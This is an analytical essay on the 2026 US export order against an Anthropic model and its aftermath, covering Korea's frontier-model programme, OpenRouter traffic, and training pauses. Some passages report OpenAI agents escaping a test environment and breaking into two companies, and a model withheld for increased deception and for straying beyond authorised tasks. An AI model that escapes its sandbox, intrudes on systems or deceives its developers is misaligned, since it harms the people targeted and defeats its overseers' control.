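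The order still mattered to Korean officials after Washington lifted it. On August 31 Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the president's AI council, warned that such controls could return at any time and said Korea had to keep its ability to build frontier models (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026). In September the government proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 Nvidia processors and the rest training data, and that participating companies would have to match the government's investment.

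This is better evidence than DeepSeek's fundraising after the April announcement, because Korean officials publicly named the restriction itself as a reason for building more. However, the order was one reason among several. Korea had started a national model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the leading models' performance (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In September, the ministry justified the new money by pointing to the very powerful models that global companies kept releasing (Joo, 2026). Korea might have responded to those models with a large programme even if it had never lost access to one.

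The programme is due to start in March 2027, so it hasn't sped anyone up yet. Its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, and about 83% of the public money would go to an American chipmaker. American officials may therefore find this backfire tolerable. People who worry about how many countries are racing to build very capable AI have more reason to object.

Elsewhere the reaction was mostly talk. India was debating a $5 billion fund for its own AI, and advisers to Andy Burnham, then the likely next British prime minister, were drafting plans to rely less on American companies. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. That would move business from one American company to another.

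### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Its figures are public, so journalists often use them to judge who gained from the order. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked eight vendors' shares of the text that users sent through OpenRouter in June and concluded that GLM took Anthropic's customers. Adding up the Chinese vendors' shares leads to a different conclusion.

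| Share of weekly traffic, June 2026 | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All five Chinese vendors | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share of traffic fell about three percentage points from the week in which it launched Fable 5 and had to withdraw it, but only 1.5 points from the week before the launch. GLM gained 6.7 points while the other four Chinese vendors lost 8.5, so Chinese models didn't gain as a group. GLM's gain is also overstated because its starting share was counted as zero. The same analysis puts an older GLM model at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, which would be at least 1.5% of the traffic.

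The longer trend in Chinese models' share doesn't turn upward in June either. Gülen (2026) reported in February, almost four months before the order, that Chinese models had a 61% market share on OpenRouter. In August, weeks after Fable 5's return, their share was still above 60%, according to Fortune (2026). Overall use therefore didn't shift away from American models while the controls were in force, or back to them when the government lifted the controls.

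American companies on OpenRouter moved towards Chinese models during 2026. Chinese models handled at least 30% of their tokens every week from early February, and as much as 46% in one week by early July, according to CNBC figures relayed by Lena Park of Forkast. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of roughly 60% for July. If the two measures are comparable, the share jumped just after Fable 5 came back. The order may have damaged customers' trust, but price is an equally good explanation, since Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48.

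OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch between models, while large companies mostly buy directly from a supplier. If switching was hard to find on OpenRouter, it was probably even rarer among those companies in the same weeks. The companies may still have changed their longer-term plans in ways that don't appear in any traffic data.

### Graylin and Rosenwasser's case that denial speeds rivals up

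Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, apply the strong claim to both chips and models. They say that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have pushed China to build a cheaper, open and self-sufficient industry. In their view, the June order then showed every foreign government and business that access to American AI can end overnight, so the rational response is to look for alternatives, and the most available ones are Chinese open models. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals would bar many of the engineers from their own work.

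The point about trust is the strongest part of the argument, and Korea's behaviour supports it. The evidence that denial helped Chinese developers is much weaker. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite Chinese models' 61% share of OpenRouter traffic, the same share Gülen had reported in February. They also say the timing of GLM-5.2, Fugu and an open model from Rio de Janeiro's city government was no coincidence. The releases may have been timed for marketing, but that doesn't show that anyone built a model sooner. The gap between American and Chinese models could also be narrowing because of distillation, better methods or cheaper computing, and DeepSeek itself has said that a lack of chips has held it back.

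The best case for the order is that a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could do great harm if its safeguards failed, and that the government got a stronger filter and promises of earlier testing in exchange for 18 days of disruption. The available substitutes weren't equivalent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, notes that GLM-5.2 could spot many of the same flaws as Mythos but that nothing indicated it could combine them into working attacks by itself. Chinese developers also couldn't collect answers from a model that nobody could use.

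This defence would be more persuasive if the order had covered only Mythos 5, or only the dangerous answers. The order cut off security teams that were using the model to repair software, and CEPA concludes that the order hurt defenders. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak also exposed nothing unusual. A narrower order would have kept most of the protection and given foreign governments less reason to doubt their supply.

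### Whether Anthropic's warnings invited the order

The April announcement may have advertised the danger most effectively to Anthropic's own government. A *Financial Times* analysis, republished by Ars Technica as *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that Anthropic's public statements during 2026 used about 5 words about risk, regulation or restrictions per 1,000, compared with 0.6 in OpenAI's. *The Munition in Every Press Release*, by twmrg, argues that the Commerce Department had weak legal authority and could rely on what Anthropic had already said about its own models. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

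The *Financial Times* count probably exaggerates the difference a little, since Anthropic's statements about the order itself would add to its total. OpenAI, which had talked about risk far less, provides a partial test of the theory. In the same month, the government asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking skill in general, not just about the company that talked about it most. But this was a request, not an order like the one Anthropic received. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly didn't plan similar export controls on comparable models, and the defence secretary, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

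If the warnings helped bring about the order, they slowed Anthropic before they sped up anyone else. In the race models, the danger comes from a competitor's response, and none of them includes a government that restrains the leader in response to its warning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces Washington's new role as gatekeeper to the April disclosure. Restraining the leader also makes the next company less willing to describe a dangerous model candidly, so competitors and defenders would learn less from its announcements.

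### GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Astra and a pause in training

OpenAI complied with the request and first released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. Sam Altman objected to the government "picking winners and losers", a phrase an OpenAI researcher had used in April about Anthropic's limited release. The preview came within weeks of the export order and gave foreign customers another reason to worry about relying on American models, so their effects are hard to separate.

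In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into two companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said the incident had led OpenAI to pause its model training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to support an international way of slowing development. The signatories said that competition prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording.

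In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, but it must have been training the model well before it could have known of OpenAI's decision.

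Amodei went further on November 30, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

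These events are too recent to have visibly affected competitors' budgets or training schedules. Reactions to earlier calls for restraint were mixed. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. At about the same time, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

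The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect can be much shorter than the delay if a competitor is close behind. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic would have reached a dangerous capability on March 1 and a competitor on March 4, a six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone the capability's first appearance by only three days. Research that continues during the delay would reduce the effect further.

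### Announcing a halt and announcing a capability

An announced halt gives competitors much less useful information than an announced capability. It contains no proof that a new method works, no test scores to aim at and no outputs to copy. Competitors do learn that the leader will pause for a while, which makes catching up a little more likely. In the earlier investment example, where a laboratory needs a 0.4 chance of success to enter, news of a competitor's success could raise its estimate from 0.3 to 0.9. News of a six-week pause might raise it from 0.38 to 0.41, which would matter only to a laboratory already close to entering.

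The stated reason for a halt can itself be informative. Competitors learned from OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra that a stronger model may also be more deceptive, a problem they have reason to avoid themselves. They also learned that OpenAI had a model nearly ready, though everyone who follows the industry would have assumed so. Amodei's explanation revealed less, since he cited no incident.

Unlike a ban, a halt in releases takes nothing away from existing customers, so it shouldn't send them suddenly searching for substitutes. Over several months, however, customers who want the newest model may buy it from another company, much as they could buy other video generators while OpenAI kept Sora in preview.

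Unlike a capability announcement, a halt may also lead competitors who are racing out of fear to slow down. For that to happen, they have to know about the pause and believe it is real, and they can check that Anthropic isn't releasing models much more easily than they can check that it isn't training one.

The delay is so small that the competitors' response decides whether the halt achieves anything. If the estimate of two to three days is right, a close competitor that responded by speeding up its work by three days would cancel the whole gain. If one or two other leading laboratories also postponed their training, the delay could be many times longer.
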